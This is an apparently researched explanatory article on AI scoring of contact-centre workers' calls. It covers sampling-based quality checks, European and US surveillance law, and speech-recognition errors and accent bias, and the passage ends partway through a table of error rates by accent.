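# AI scoring of employees' conversations and human oversight of the results

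## How employers came to score every conversation

Automated conversation scoring uses software to grade what workers say to customers. In most new systems a language model does the grading. This is a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions about a document in ordinary words. The employer records a call or saves a chat, the model grades it against a list of questions, and a manager receives the result. The practice developed in call centres, which many firms now call contact centres because the same staff also answer emails, chats and social media messages. It is one form of what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to do work that supervisors used to do, such as assigning, monitoring, evaluating, rewarding or disciplining workers.

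Managers who forward a failed call's grade to the worker without checking it are not supervising the software, though to an outsider they can look the same as managers who listen to the call and disagree with the grade.

### Grading by sample

Contact centres checked the work of their staff, known in the trade as agents, long before they had software for it. In quality assurance, or QA, a reviewer checks an agent's recorded conversations against a rubric, a list of set standards written as questions, usually with yes or no answers. According to *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control*, an IBM research report (Park, 2008), each question carries points that a yes earns, and a call is good if its total clears the company's threshold. Some questions are easy to answer by ear, such as whether the agent followed the script for the greeting. But to judge whether the agent gave the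 correct solution, the reviewer has to know the product and the company's policy, and perhaps look things up outside the call.

Reviewers heard only a small share of employees' conversations. Zweig, Siohan and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Quality Monitoring in the Call Center with ASR and Maximum Entropy*, put the usual share at "a fraction of a percent". They attributed this to cost, since paying one person to take a call and another to listen to it at least doubles the call's price. Supervisors at Continental Airlines listened to 1,000 to 1,500 calls a month, 2 to 3 percent of the total, according to Speech Technology's *Advanced Analytics Offer Greater Precision*. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, give less than 5 percent as typical. They did their work at Observe.AI, which sells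 scoring software.

*LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at Nashville's emergency call centre reviewed 3.32 percent of calls by hand, some 2,000 to 2,300 a month, and spent 11.5 minutes on each. Those figures imply a total of 60,000 to 70,000 calls a month. Reviewing all of them at that pace would take around 12,000 hours a month, or full-time work for about 75 people.

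A sample that small is a poor guide to any one worker's performance. Someone who takes 800 calls a month would have 24 graded at a rate of 3 percent, and fewer than eight at the rate that Zweig and colleagues gave. One bad afternoon could pull down the month's average or be missed entirely. This was some consolation to workers, since most of the time nobody was listening to them.

### What language models changed

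The idea of scoring every call predates language models. Zweig and colleagues designed their 2006 system to transcribe all the calls coming into a centre and rank them from worst to best. IBM's own rubric had 31 questions, and the software answered 21 of them by searching for set phrases. For instance, "anything else" counted towards the proper closing script. A second, statistical component used features such as hesitations and long silences to estimate how likely a call was to be in the worst fifth. Reviewers could then focus on the calls ranked best and worst.

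This was an early form of the flag, a mark by the software that sends a conversation to a human reviewer. The software can flag an acceptable conversation, which is a false flag, or fail to flag a faulty one, which is a missed case. Both happened in IBM's test, which used 195 calls that people had already graded. The worst fifth came to 39 calls, and the 39 that the software ranked worst included 44 percent of these, or about 17. A reviewer who listened only to the software's 39 would have heard 17 bad calls and 22 false flags, and another 22 bad calls would have been missed cases. Picking 39 calls at random would have turned up about eight bad ones. The software's advantage over chance was larger when reviewers had time for only a few calls, where it found about three times as many bad ones. Zweig and colleagues wrote that such a system could either replace the human reviewers or make them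 more efficient, two uses with very different consequences for the worker on the phone.

Phrase-matching could not score ten of the 31 questions. Two years later, Park trained a separate statistical classifier for each question in a car company's rubric, using 310 calls that people had graded. The system correctly sorted 72.7 percent of 77 test calls into good and bad. People had rated 70 percent of the training calls good, so a program that passed every call would have done nearly as well on a similar mix.

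Phrase-matching remained in commercial use for years. In *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, Christl (2023) examined the manuals of Genesys, a leading vendor that said its cloud system managed 720,000 workers. An employer could have the software check every transcript for a missing greeting, a customer's threat to "sue", or unwelcome phrases from the worker such as "calm down" and "I just work here".

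An employer using a language model does not need the phrase list or the hundreds of graded calls. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) describes the simplest version of the task, in which the model receives the transcript and one question per criterion, such as whether the agent verified the caller's identity, and answers each yes or no. In the systems that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested, the model also gives each verdict a confidence score from 0 to 100 and writes coaching notes on the worker's strengths and weaknesses. Anyone who can phrase a question can add it to the rubric, including the questions that IBM's researchers set aside because they seemed to need human-level knowledge of the world, such as whether the agent had used every available resource to solve the problem. The model will answer these questions even when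 the transcript does not contain enough information to settle them.

### The employer's case

The first reason to score every conversation is coverage. With random sampling, reviewers spend most of their time on ordinary calls, and a 3 percent sample will probably miss a rare serious failure, such as a wrong instruction to an emergency caller.

Employers also hope that software will be more consistent than human reviewers, who differ from one another and have their own biases. Software applies identically worded questions to every call, but this does not guarantee consistent answers, and managers disagree about the benefit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers and summarised the results in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Sixty percent thought that algorithmic management tools of all kinds had improved their own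 decisions. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

Coaching is another reason to score every conversation. Chen and colleagues point out that late feedback is much less useful because the call-taker no longer remembers the details. A model can provide feedback soon after every call.

The clearest figures on automated scoring are for the time it saves. The system that Chen and colleagues built for Nashville uses a language model to check calls against 2,215 requirements from the centre's procedures. Reviewing a call by hand took 11.5 minutes, and they estimate that the system saved 11 of those, or 311.85 working hours over 1,701 calls. That leaves a person about thirty seconds to check each result, which is a little worrying because it is too short to replay more than a fragment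 of most calls. An employer who wants a person to check every grade carefully has to give up most of the time saved.

### Co-op Legal Services

On 8 October 2026 The Guardian reported that Co-op Legal Services, a law firm owned by the British grocery and funerals group Co-op, was using a system built on an OpenAI model to record, analyse and score its staff's phone calls with clients. Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, and bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) relay the details. The system covers dozens of staff, who answer questions about wills, probate and estates, some from people who have recently lost a relative. It assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives the call a percentage score. Managers receive pass and fail scores and use them to evaluate employees' performance. The firm had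 introduced the system within the previous two months, partly to improve sales.

A whistleblower called the practice "oppressive and dystopian". One worker, speaking anonymously, compared it with the older method of checking a sample of conversations: "It's different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes." The complaint is that every conversation is monitored, which is what employers value most about the practice, and it would still apply if every score were correct.

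The company rejected the criticism. Its spokesman told Rose that AI allowed the firm to review all conversations, keep standards high and give colleagues better-informed coaching. The firm said it had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and that staff had not mentioned it negatively in a recent survey. It was confident that it met the requirements of the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales. It also said that the tool did not make decisions and only supported staff.

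Neither side's evidence is strong. Two months is a short time for grievances to build up, and in a group of a few dozen people a complainant may be easy to identify, and an anonymous worker cannot speak for the rest. The claim that the tool makes no decisions may be true on paper, since managers evaluate staff, but an outsider learns little from it about how they do so. An adviser who took ten calls a day would receive more than 500 verdicts daily, far more than a manager could check by listening. The spokesman promised that human judgement would stay "at the heart of every client relationship", but that concerns how the firm treats its clients. In the reply that Rose printed, he did not mention who checks a fail or how an adviser might dispute one.

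### Beyond the call centre

Call centres were the natural place to start because they already recorded every call. Christl finds the same style of management in sales, back-office work, technical advice and remote nursing. The software searches emails and chats in much the same way as call transcripts. According to bdnews24.com, Burger King announced earlier in 2026 that it would use AI to track customer interactions in the United States, and teachers at Multiverse, a British training company, have described the blanket AI monitoring of their online classes as "remorseless".

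The best figures on adoption come from the OECD's survey, published in full as *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The survey asked managers about 15 kinds of tool, including one that monitors the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, gives the figure for that tool in its statement *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025).

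| Share of firms that use | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| tools to evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| monitoring of conversations and communications | 55% | 6% | 8% |

People usually quote the top row, but it is the least informative here because a firm counts as an adopter if it has a single tool, which may be a shift scheduler with no AI in it. The bottom row is much closer to the subject, but it also combines older phrase-matching with language models, and the OECD published its results in February 2025, a long time ago in this field. The gap between the United States and Europe is still striking. The OECD suggests that regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and negotiation between them may all contribute to the lower rates for the more intrusive tools.

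Surveys of workers give lower figures than surveys of firms, because a firm counts as an adopter even when a tool is used on only some of its staff. For *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70,316 people across the EU in 2024 and 2025. Software monitored the working hours of 37 percent of workers. About 9 percent had jobs that combined digital monitoring of their activity with automatic evaluation, most often in finance and insurance.

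Managers who use these tools, and who would have to notice a wrong score, also have doubts about them. In the OECD's survey, 28 percent of them said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they could not follow the software's logic.

### The path of one conversation

Between the customer's first word and the worker's file there can be eight steps. Not every employer uses all of them.

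1. The employer records the call. Some products record the worker's screen as well.
2. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript. Chats and emails skip this step.
3. A language model answers the rubric's questions from the transcript, and the answers add up to a score.
4. Software labels the words or the voice as positive, negative or neutral. Some products also claim to rate empathy or friendliness.
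5. The employer combines the results of many conversations into an overall rating of the worker.
6. The software flags some conversations for a person to look at.
7. A reviewer reads or listens to the flagged conversations and keeps or changes the verdict.
8. A worker who disagrees with the result appeals, if the employer offers a way to do so.

Mistakes made early in this list easily affect the later steps, and are harder to trace back and correct. Suppose the speech recogniser garbles the sentence in which an adviser checks the caller's identity. The model sees only the transcript, so it marks the check as not done, and the adviser's rating drops a little. If the drop is too small to trigger a flag, no reviewer hears the recording, and the adviser cannot appeal against the error without knowing about it.

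Two European laws affect most of these steps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in amended form, governs what employers may do with personal data, including recordings of staff, and restricts important decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, places duties on suppliers and users of AI systems according to the risk involved. The OECD notes that the Act covers only some algorithmic management tools, because many contain no AI.

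## Recording workers' conversations and what surveillance law allows

Contact centre software collects more than sound. The Genesys software that Christl examined can record the agent's screen along with the conversation. Each call also produces metadata, or information other than its content: how long the phone rang, how long the customer waited on hold, how long the agent spent on notes afterwards, and whether the agent hung up first. An agent who stops taking calls has to pick a reason from a list, such as "lunch break", which the software logs.

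Office workers can leave a similar record through their computers. According to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), 26 Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and emails, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off. A federal judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

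Employers keep these records for very different lengths of time. EU rules on investment services require firms to record calls about clients' orders and keep them for five years. Genesys offered its customers "unlimited storage". Budapest Bank in Hungary kept each call and its analysis in its scoring software for 45 days, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. An employer that still has last year's calls can use a language model to grade them all again on a new question. But the recording is also a worker's best evidence against a wrong score, and 45 days is too short for a worker who first sees the score at a quarterly review.

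Several companies may handle the same call. Genesys announced in 2022 that it would stop selling new customers software that runs on their own servers, so these customers' recordings now go to a cloud that Genesys operates. If a firm outsources its customer service, the outsourcing company also handles the call, and the language model may come from another supplier. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles recordings only on the employer's instructions is a "processor", with limited duties. If it uses them for its own purposes, such as improving its products, it becomes responsible for them in its own right and needs its own legal justification.

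### The GDPR's tests

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a lawful basis for each purpose for using personal data, so a basis for recording a call does not automatically cover scoring it. Of the six bases the GDPR lists, the most relevant here are the worker's consent, a legal obligation, and the employer's legitimate interests. An investment firm can cite a legal obligation for recording its clients' orders, but not for grading the staff who took them, because the rule on orders does not require grading.

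The GDPR's purpose limitation principle also restricts the reuse of data for new purposes. Christl found a vendor ignoring this principle. In 2021, Genesys advised clients on its website to keep every interaction for compliance and legal reasons, then added, "This makes it easy to monitor agent productivity." Genesys has since removed the passage.

Consent is usually the wrong legal basis for recording workers' conversations, even though it looks like the simplest. Under the GDPR, people must give consent freely and be able to withdraw it at any time. Workers depend on their employer for wages and can seldom refuse without worrying about the consequences, so European regulators accept their consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing would have no adverse consequences. A scoring system could hardly work on the basis of consent anyway, because the advisers with the weakest scores could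 withdraw, and the employer would lose the scores it most wanted.

That leaves legitimate interests, which requires the employer to pass a three-part test. The employer must have a lawful aim, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and the worker's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Checking the quality of customer service easily passes the first part.

Necessity is harder to show for a system that scores every call. The employer must show that no less intrusive method would do the job reasonably well, and contact centres managed for decades by checking small samples of calls. The employer's best answer is that samples miss rare and serious failures. This is convincing for an emergency line but less so where the aim is partly to improve sales, as at Co-op Legal Services, although bad advice about a will can be expensive too. An employer could narrow the system, for instance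 by scoring every call on two or three safety questions and using a sample of calls for the other questions.

Before monitoring begins, the employer must also tell workers what data it collects, why and on what legal basis, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the steps that will reduce them. Systematic monitoring of staff normally needs one. If the risk stays high after those steps, the employer must consult the regulator before starting.

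### Bărbulescu v. Romania

Human rights law adds further rules, which also apply in the UK and other countries outside the EU. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu had a Yahoo Messenger account for answering his employer's customers, and he also used his messaging accounts to write to his brother and his fiancée. The company had forbidden personal use of its equipment, and he had signed a copy of the rules. In July 2007 it confronted him with charts of his internet activity, and he replied that he had used the work account only for work. Fifty minutes later the company showed him a 45-page transcript of his private messages, and it later dismissed him.

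Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The Grand Chamber, the European court's highest formation, held that they had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. The vote was eleven to six, according to the court's press release, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The judgment does not forbid monitoring. It gives national courts six matters to weigh:

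1. whether the employer told the employee clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor communications and how;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, whether it covered all of them, whether it had a time limit and how many people saw the results;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
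4. whether a less intrusive method could have achieved the same aim;
5. what the monitoring led to for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the aim it had declared;
6. whether the employee had adequate safeguards, above all against an employer reading content without prior warning.

The court was strict on the first point. Bărbulescu knew that the company banned personal use and had dismissed a colleague for breaking the ban, but the court did not treat this as notice that someone might read his messages. By the same reasoning, an adviser who knows that calls "may be recorded for training" has not necessarily been told that a language model will grade each one.

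Scoring every call seems to count against the employer under the second point, since the software examines the content of every call, usually with no end date. The employer has a stronger case on its reasons for monitoring. Bărbulescu's messages were private, while an adviser's call with a client is the job itself, and the court accepted that employers may set up ways to check that staff do their work adequately. Private matters still come up in work calls, for instance when an adviser tells a grieving client about a death in her own family. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh these factors, though an employer that gave no clear notice would probably lose.

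### Works councils and British guidance

In some countries an employer also has to negotiate with its workforce. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them inside a company, has a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The employer may not introduce such a system without the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. German law also entitles the council to an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system. Co-determination is a stronger check than anything in the GDPR, because the council can bargain over the rubric, the retention period and the use of scores in discipline before the software scores any calls.

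A works council cannot waive the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024, in a German case about personnel software, that an agreement between an employer and its works council must meet the regulation's general requirements, including necessity, and that courts may review the agreement in full.

British workers have no comparable veto. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance advises employers to choose the least intrusive means, to tell workers what they monitor and why, and to avoid relying on consent. It also advises them to consult workers or their representatives when planning the monitoring, unless they have a good reason not to. An employer that follows this advice can still go ahead if its staff object.

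### The Budapest Bank fine

Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, applied most of these tests to AI analysis of calls in a decision of 8 February 2022. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and its software analysed the new ones each night. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) describes how the software looked for keywords, long silences and people talking over each other, and estimated the customer's satisfaction from the speed, volume and tone of the voices. The software then listed customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and bank staff went through the list and decided whom to call back.

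The software, which began as a tool for keeping customers, analysed the employees' voices too. The bank used the results to rate the quality of their work and make them more efficient, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. The authority found that the bank had given the employees no system of protections.

The bank failed on nearly every count:

- **Notice.** The privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and complaint prevention but gave no real information about voice analysis. The bank's explanation, Lewis Silkin reports, was that telling customers would have made the introduction to calls too long.
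- **Lawful basis.** The bank relied on legitimate interests, but it ran together its separate aims of keeping customers and improving efficiency, and it did not seriously weigh them against the rights of the people on the calls.
- **Right to object.** Customers had no technical means of opting out.
- **Impact assessment.** The bank's own assessment rated the processing as high-risk and then offered no substantive measures to reduce the risk.

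According to Lewis Silkin, the authority also considered the technology disproportionate because it was inadequate and therefore unsuitable for the bank's aims. This reasoning has consequences beyond emotion detection. An employer can hardly call a tool necessary if it does not measure what the employer wants to measure, so a high error rate in transcripts or grades is a legal problem as well as a practical one.

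NAIH fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 at the EDPB's conversion. This was Hungary's largest data protection fine at the time, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case*. NAIH had earlier fined an employer one million forints for going through the mailbox of a worker on sick leave without warning, according to CMS's *Data authority issues two fines for unlawful access to workplace emails* (2020). It ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to bring the remaining processing into line with the GDPR. It also told the bank to use only the employee data it needed and to inform employees properly.

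CMS points out that the Hungarian authority, NAIH, did not declare AI analysis of customer calls unlawful in itself. But it hinted that only informed, freely given consent could justify this kind of processing. A customer might be able to give that consent if the bank offered another line without the analysis, but an employee mostly cannot, so on a strict reading an employer would have no basis for analysing the staff side of the call in this way. In another decision, on recorded footage of employees, NAIH held that monitoring staff to raise the intensity or quality of their work would be unlawful, according to a law firm's summary on PogoWasRight. Other European regulators need not follow Hungary on either point, and a system that grades transcripts without inferring emotions would be easier to justify. The EU has since banned most emotion recognition at work.

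Regulators have continued to punish careless monitoring of staff. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the regional government of Lombardy €50,000 over the metadata it kept on employees' emails and web browsing, a kind of data many employers regard as harmless.

### Wiretap law in the United States

American wiretap law is narrower than the GDPR. It covers listening in or recording without consent and has no general test of necessity. The federal Wiretap Act normally requires only one party to a call to consent, and an employer can usually get that consent by having new staff accept a monitoring policy. About a dozen states require everyone on the call to consent, at least in some circumstances, which is why so many companies start calls by announcing that they may record them.

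California is one of those states. Its Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) allows people to sue for $5,000 per violation, so a class action over a busy phone line can involve very large sums. Customers have used the act to sue companies that supply AI call analysis. They argue that an announcement from the business they called does not cover a separate company that transcribes and analyses the call as it happens.

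The longest-running of these cases, *Ambriz v. Google*, began in 2023. It concerns a Google product that transcribes calls and suggests replies to the human agent, as Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains. Businesses including Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot used it, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. A judge dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 but let an amended version proceed in February 2025.

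A company may record its own calls with a machine, so a vendor that serves only as the company's tool is not an eavesdropper. Some California judges treat the vendor as an outsider only if it uses the calls for its own purposes. The judge in *Ambriz* held that being capable of such use was enough, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), and her reasoning was important for the whole industry. Another federal court in California took the same view that November in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that spots phrases, detects sentiment and produces dashboards for the client. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, conclude that "this call may be recorded" may not be sufficient warning when a third party analyses the call live.

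Vendors have won cases in which they also carried the call. In December 2025 a San Francisco court rejected a CIPA claim against Dialpad, ruling that Dialpad is a telephone company and its AI is part of the phone service, according to Keker, Van Nest & Peters' *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law* (2025), which was written by Dialpad's own lawyers. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over calls to dental clinics that RingCentral's software had transcribed, summarised and scored for sentiment. Farley and Saladrigas explain that the plaintiff had sued only under the federal act, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. The court treated the AI analysis as essential to RingCentral's service. Oddly, a vendor that also sells the phone line therefore has a better defence than one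 that only analyses the conversation, even if the analysis is exactly the same.

One section of CIPA covers calls between landline, cellular and cordless telephones. In June 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California found in *Guerra v. Papa John's* that the section did not apply to call centre workers using computers on wired internet connections, because they had none of these telephones. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) welcomes the decision as a fundamental shift, but the law firm is writing for companies that face such claims, and even it recommends a clear recording announcement as the main protection. The decision does not affect the sections at issue in *Ambriz* and *Valencia*.

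The law is still unsettled. The judges who let *Ambriz* and *Valencia* go ahead decided only that the complaints described a possible violation, not that a vendor had broken the law. In August 2026 Google was again asking the court to dismiss the claims against it. The plaintiffs replied that Google could not rely on the policies of the companies that employed the agents to establish consent, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

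All of these plaintiffs are customers. If they win, companies will probably write longer announcements and vendors will promise not to use the recordings for their own purposes. The workers on these calls, who accepted the monitoring policy on their first day, would still have every call scored.

### Notice and organising in the United States

Since May 2022, New York's Civil Rights Law has required private employers that monitor phone calls, emails or internet use to give new staff written notice, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where employees can see it. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Employers do not have to justify the monitoring or explain how they score anyone. A notice saying that the employer may monitor all calls at any time by any lawful means would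 probably satisfy the law.

Federal labour law protects workers from monitoring that targets their organising. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to organise and to act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. Software that searches transcripts for "calm down" can also search them for "union", and Christl notes that Genesys customers can run such a search over the past day or across the entire database.

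In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, set out the existing rules and her plans to extend them. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022) explains that employers already break the law if they introduce monitoring in response to organising, use existing systems to look for it, or create the impression that they are doing so. They may not discipline employees who jointly protest against surveillance. Where there is a union, they must bargain over tracking technology and the use of the data it collects.

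Abruzzo wanted to go further, arguing that constant electronic monitoring can stop organising before it begins, because workers who believe their employer hears everything will not start discussing it. Paretti, Henderson and Devlin write in *NLRB General Counsel Calls for Board to Crack Down on Electronic Surveillance* that, under her proposed standard, the burden of justifying the technology would increasingly have fallen on employers. This would have brought American law a little closer to the European test of necessity.

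Her successor, acting general counsel William Cowen, withdrew the memo on 14 February 2025, along with more than a dozen others. He gave an unsustainable backlog of cases as his main reason, MacDonald and Carter report in *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rescinds Controversial Memoranda*. General counsels use such memos to tell the agency's staff which arguments to pursue, but the memos do not bind the board. The withdrawal therefore ended the attempt to create a new standard but left the older rules in place. The board could still change those rules, as the Senate has since confirmed a third Republican member. In *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*, Law360 expects the board to reconsider union-friendly precedents from the Biden years. The main surveillance rulings that Abruzzo cited may be safer than most because they predate those years, and several date from 2018 and 2019, during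 Donald Trump's first term.

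## Turning speech into text, and whose speech is misheard

A language model that grades calls usually works from a transcript produced by a speech recogniser. Most recognisers handle only short stretches of sound, so the software cuts the recording into segments. In most current systems, an encoder turns each segment into numbers that describe the sound, and a decoder then writes the words one after another, choosing text that fits both the sound and the words before it. Using the earlier words helps the decoder identify a mumbled word, such as "conditions" after "terms and", but it can also lead the decoder to write a sensible sentence that nobody said.

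The transcript also has to show who was speaking. This is easy if the phone system records the agent and the customer on separate channels. If it mixes them into one track, other software has to work out from the voices who spoke when, a step called diarisation. Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, tested five such systems, and the best had an error rate of 11.2 percent. Across the systems, missed speech was the most common error, followed by confusion between speakers, especially in recordings with many voices. A call with two people should be easier, but even one swapped line can hurt the agent's score if the customer says "this is a waste of my time" and the transcript attributes it to the agent.

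When two people speak at once (crosstalk), transcripts usually put their words one after the other, according to *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), a test of speech recognisers on meetings. An agent who talked over a customer may therefore appear to have waited, and a reviewer would have to play the recording to hear the interruption.

### What the word error rate leaves out

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. A person transcribes the recording, and software compares the machine's transcript with that version:

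word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription accuracy, counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). It ignores speaker labels, as *MS-Bench* (2026) explains, so a transcript that swaps the agent and the customer throughout can still have an error rate of zero.

The formula also gives every word the same weight. Suppose an adviser has to tell a client that the fee does not include tax, and the recogniser drops the "not". If that is the only error in a 1,000-word call, the error rate is an excellent 0.1 percent, but the adviser fails a compliance question. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone saying "the metrics". The transcripts "metrics" and "the mets" both have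 an error rate of 50 percent, but only the first keeps the meaning.

Transcription errors also tend to fall on words that matter for grading. In the telecom and retail conversations examined in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), they fell mainly on names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, which make up nearly all of an identity check.

A language model can often interpret a sentence correctly despite a garbled word, so not every transcription error changes the score. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) compared models' ratings of interviews from human and machine transcripts. For two models, the ratings differed by a point or less on average, which was small for the scale. For a third model, they differed by up to two points. A rating of a whole interview draws on hundreds of sentences, so even many errors may have little effect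 on it. An error is much more likely to change the answer to a yes or no question about a single sentence.

### Phone lines and noisy rooms

Older phone connections carry only a narrow band of frequencies, and bad connections lose some of the data. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) measured the effect in Amharic, an Ethiopian language. One recogniser's error rate rose from 41 percent on studio recordings to 49 percent on a good phone line and 79 percent on a narrow one with lost data. Another recogniser's error rate was 32 percent on studio recordings but reached 84 percent by phone. An employer who relies on a supplier's figures for clean speech may therefore choose the wrong product.

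Modern mobile networks do less harm. In tests on Indian languages, *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026) found that accuracy over 3G to 5G connections was close to that on clean recordings. Background talk reduced accuracy the most, which is a problem for call centres, where staff sit in rows.

Cleaning up the sound first can make speech recognition less accurate. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) reports a test of software that isolates the caller's voice, using six noisy calls. A recogniser got 220 of the callers' words right without the software but only 120 with it, because the software had been trained on audio that did not quite match a phone line. A simple filter raised the figure to 170. Six calls are very few, but the result is a reason to test each added step on the employer's own lines.

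### Words that nobody said

Recognisers sometimes write text when there is no speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) studied Whisper, a free and widely used recogniser from OpenAI. One version, Whisper-large-v3, is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month. It wrote words for 62 percent of 42 clips of an empty room and 97 percent of 600 clips of music. Its decoder learned to produce fluent text and continues to do so when the sound contains little information, typically writing phrases such as "Thank you for watching".

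This is a practical concern because calls contain plenty of silence and hold music, although the rate on ordinary recordings is much lower. Zolkepli searched several collections for obvious cases and found them in 0.4 percent of clips from companies' conference calls, against 55 percent of clips from a noisy YouTube collection. An earlier study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), tested interviews that included people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. It found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of transcripts, and about 38 percent of these were harmful, for instance because they added violence. At the 1 percent rate, a centre that transcribes 60,000 recordings a month would have about 600 with invented passages, and a few of them could attribute an insult to an agent who never said it.

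Newer recognisers have the same fault to a lesser degree. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three of them produced text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise. Training a recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper produced words for only 17 percent of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recognised 41 percent of the phrases that people had spoken, compared with 70 percent for Whisper-large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by training on both kinds of clip, with the same phrases spoken in some and absent from others. The best version produced words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recognised 83 percent of the spoken phrases.

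### Whose speech recognisers get wrong

The best-known study of unequal accuracy, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), ran interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35 percent for black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Transcripts had more than half their words wrong for 23 percent of the black speakers' clips, against 1.6 percent of the white speakers'. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to the part of the software that processes sound rather than the part that models vocabulary and grammar.

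Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but black speakers still get the worst transcripts. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on Americans reading the same set of sentences, and black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine. The most accurate recogniser had an error rate of 8.5 percent for black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. That gap is under six percentage points, compared with 16 in 2020, though the 2020 figure came from interviews, which are harder to transcribe than reading aloud. But the ratio of the two groups' error rates has grown from about two to about three. Fewer errors mean fewer wrongly failed questions for everyone, but an employer that ranks its agents against one another should also worry about the ratio.

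*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a contact centre. It tested 12 freely available recognisers on 129 hours of role-played calls between agents and customers in 14 accents. The table gives word error rates for eight of them.

| Accent | Average of 12 recognisers | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate overall |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
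| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| South African | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

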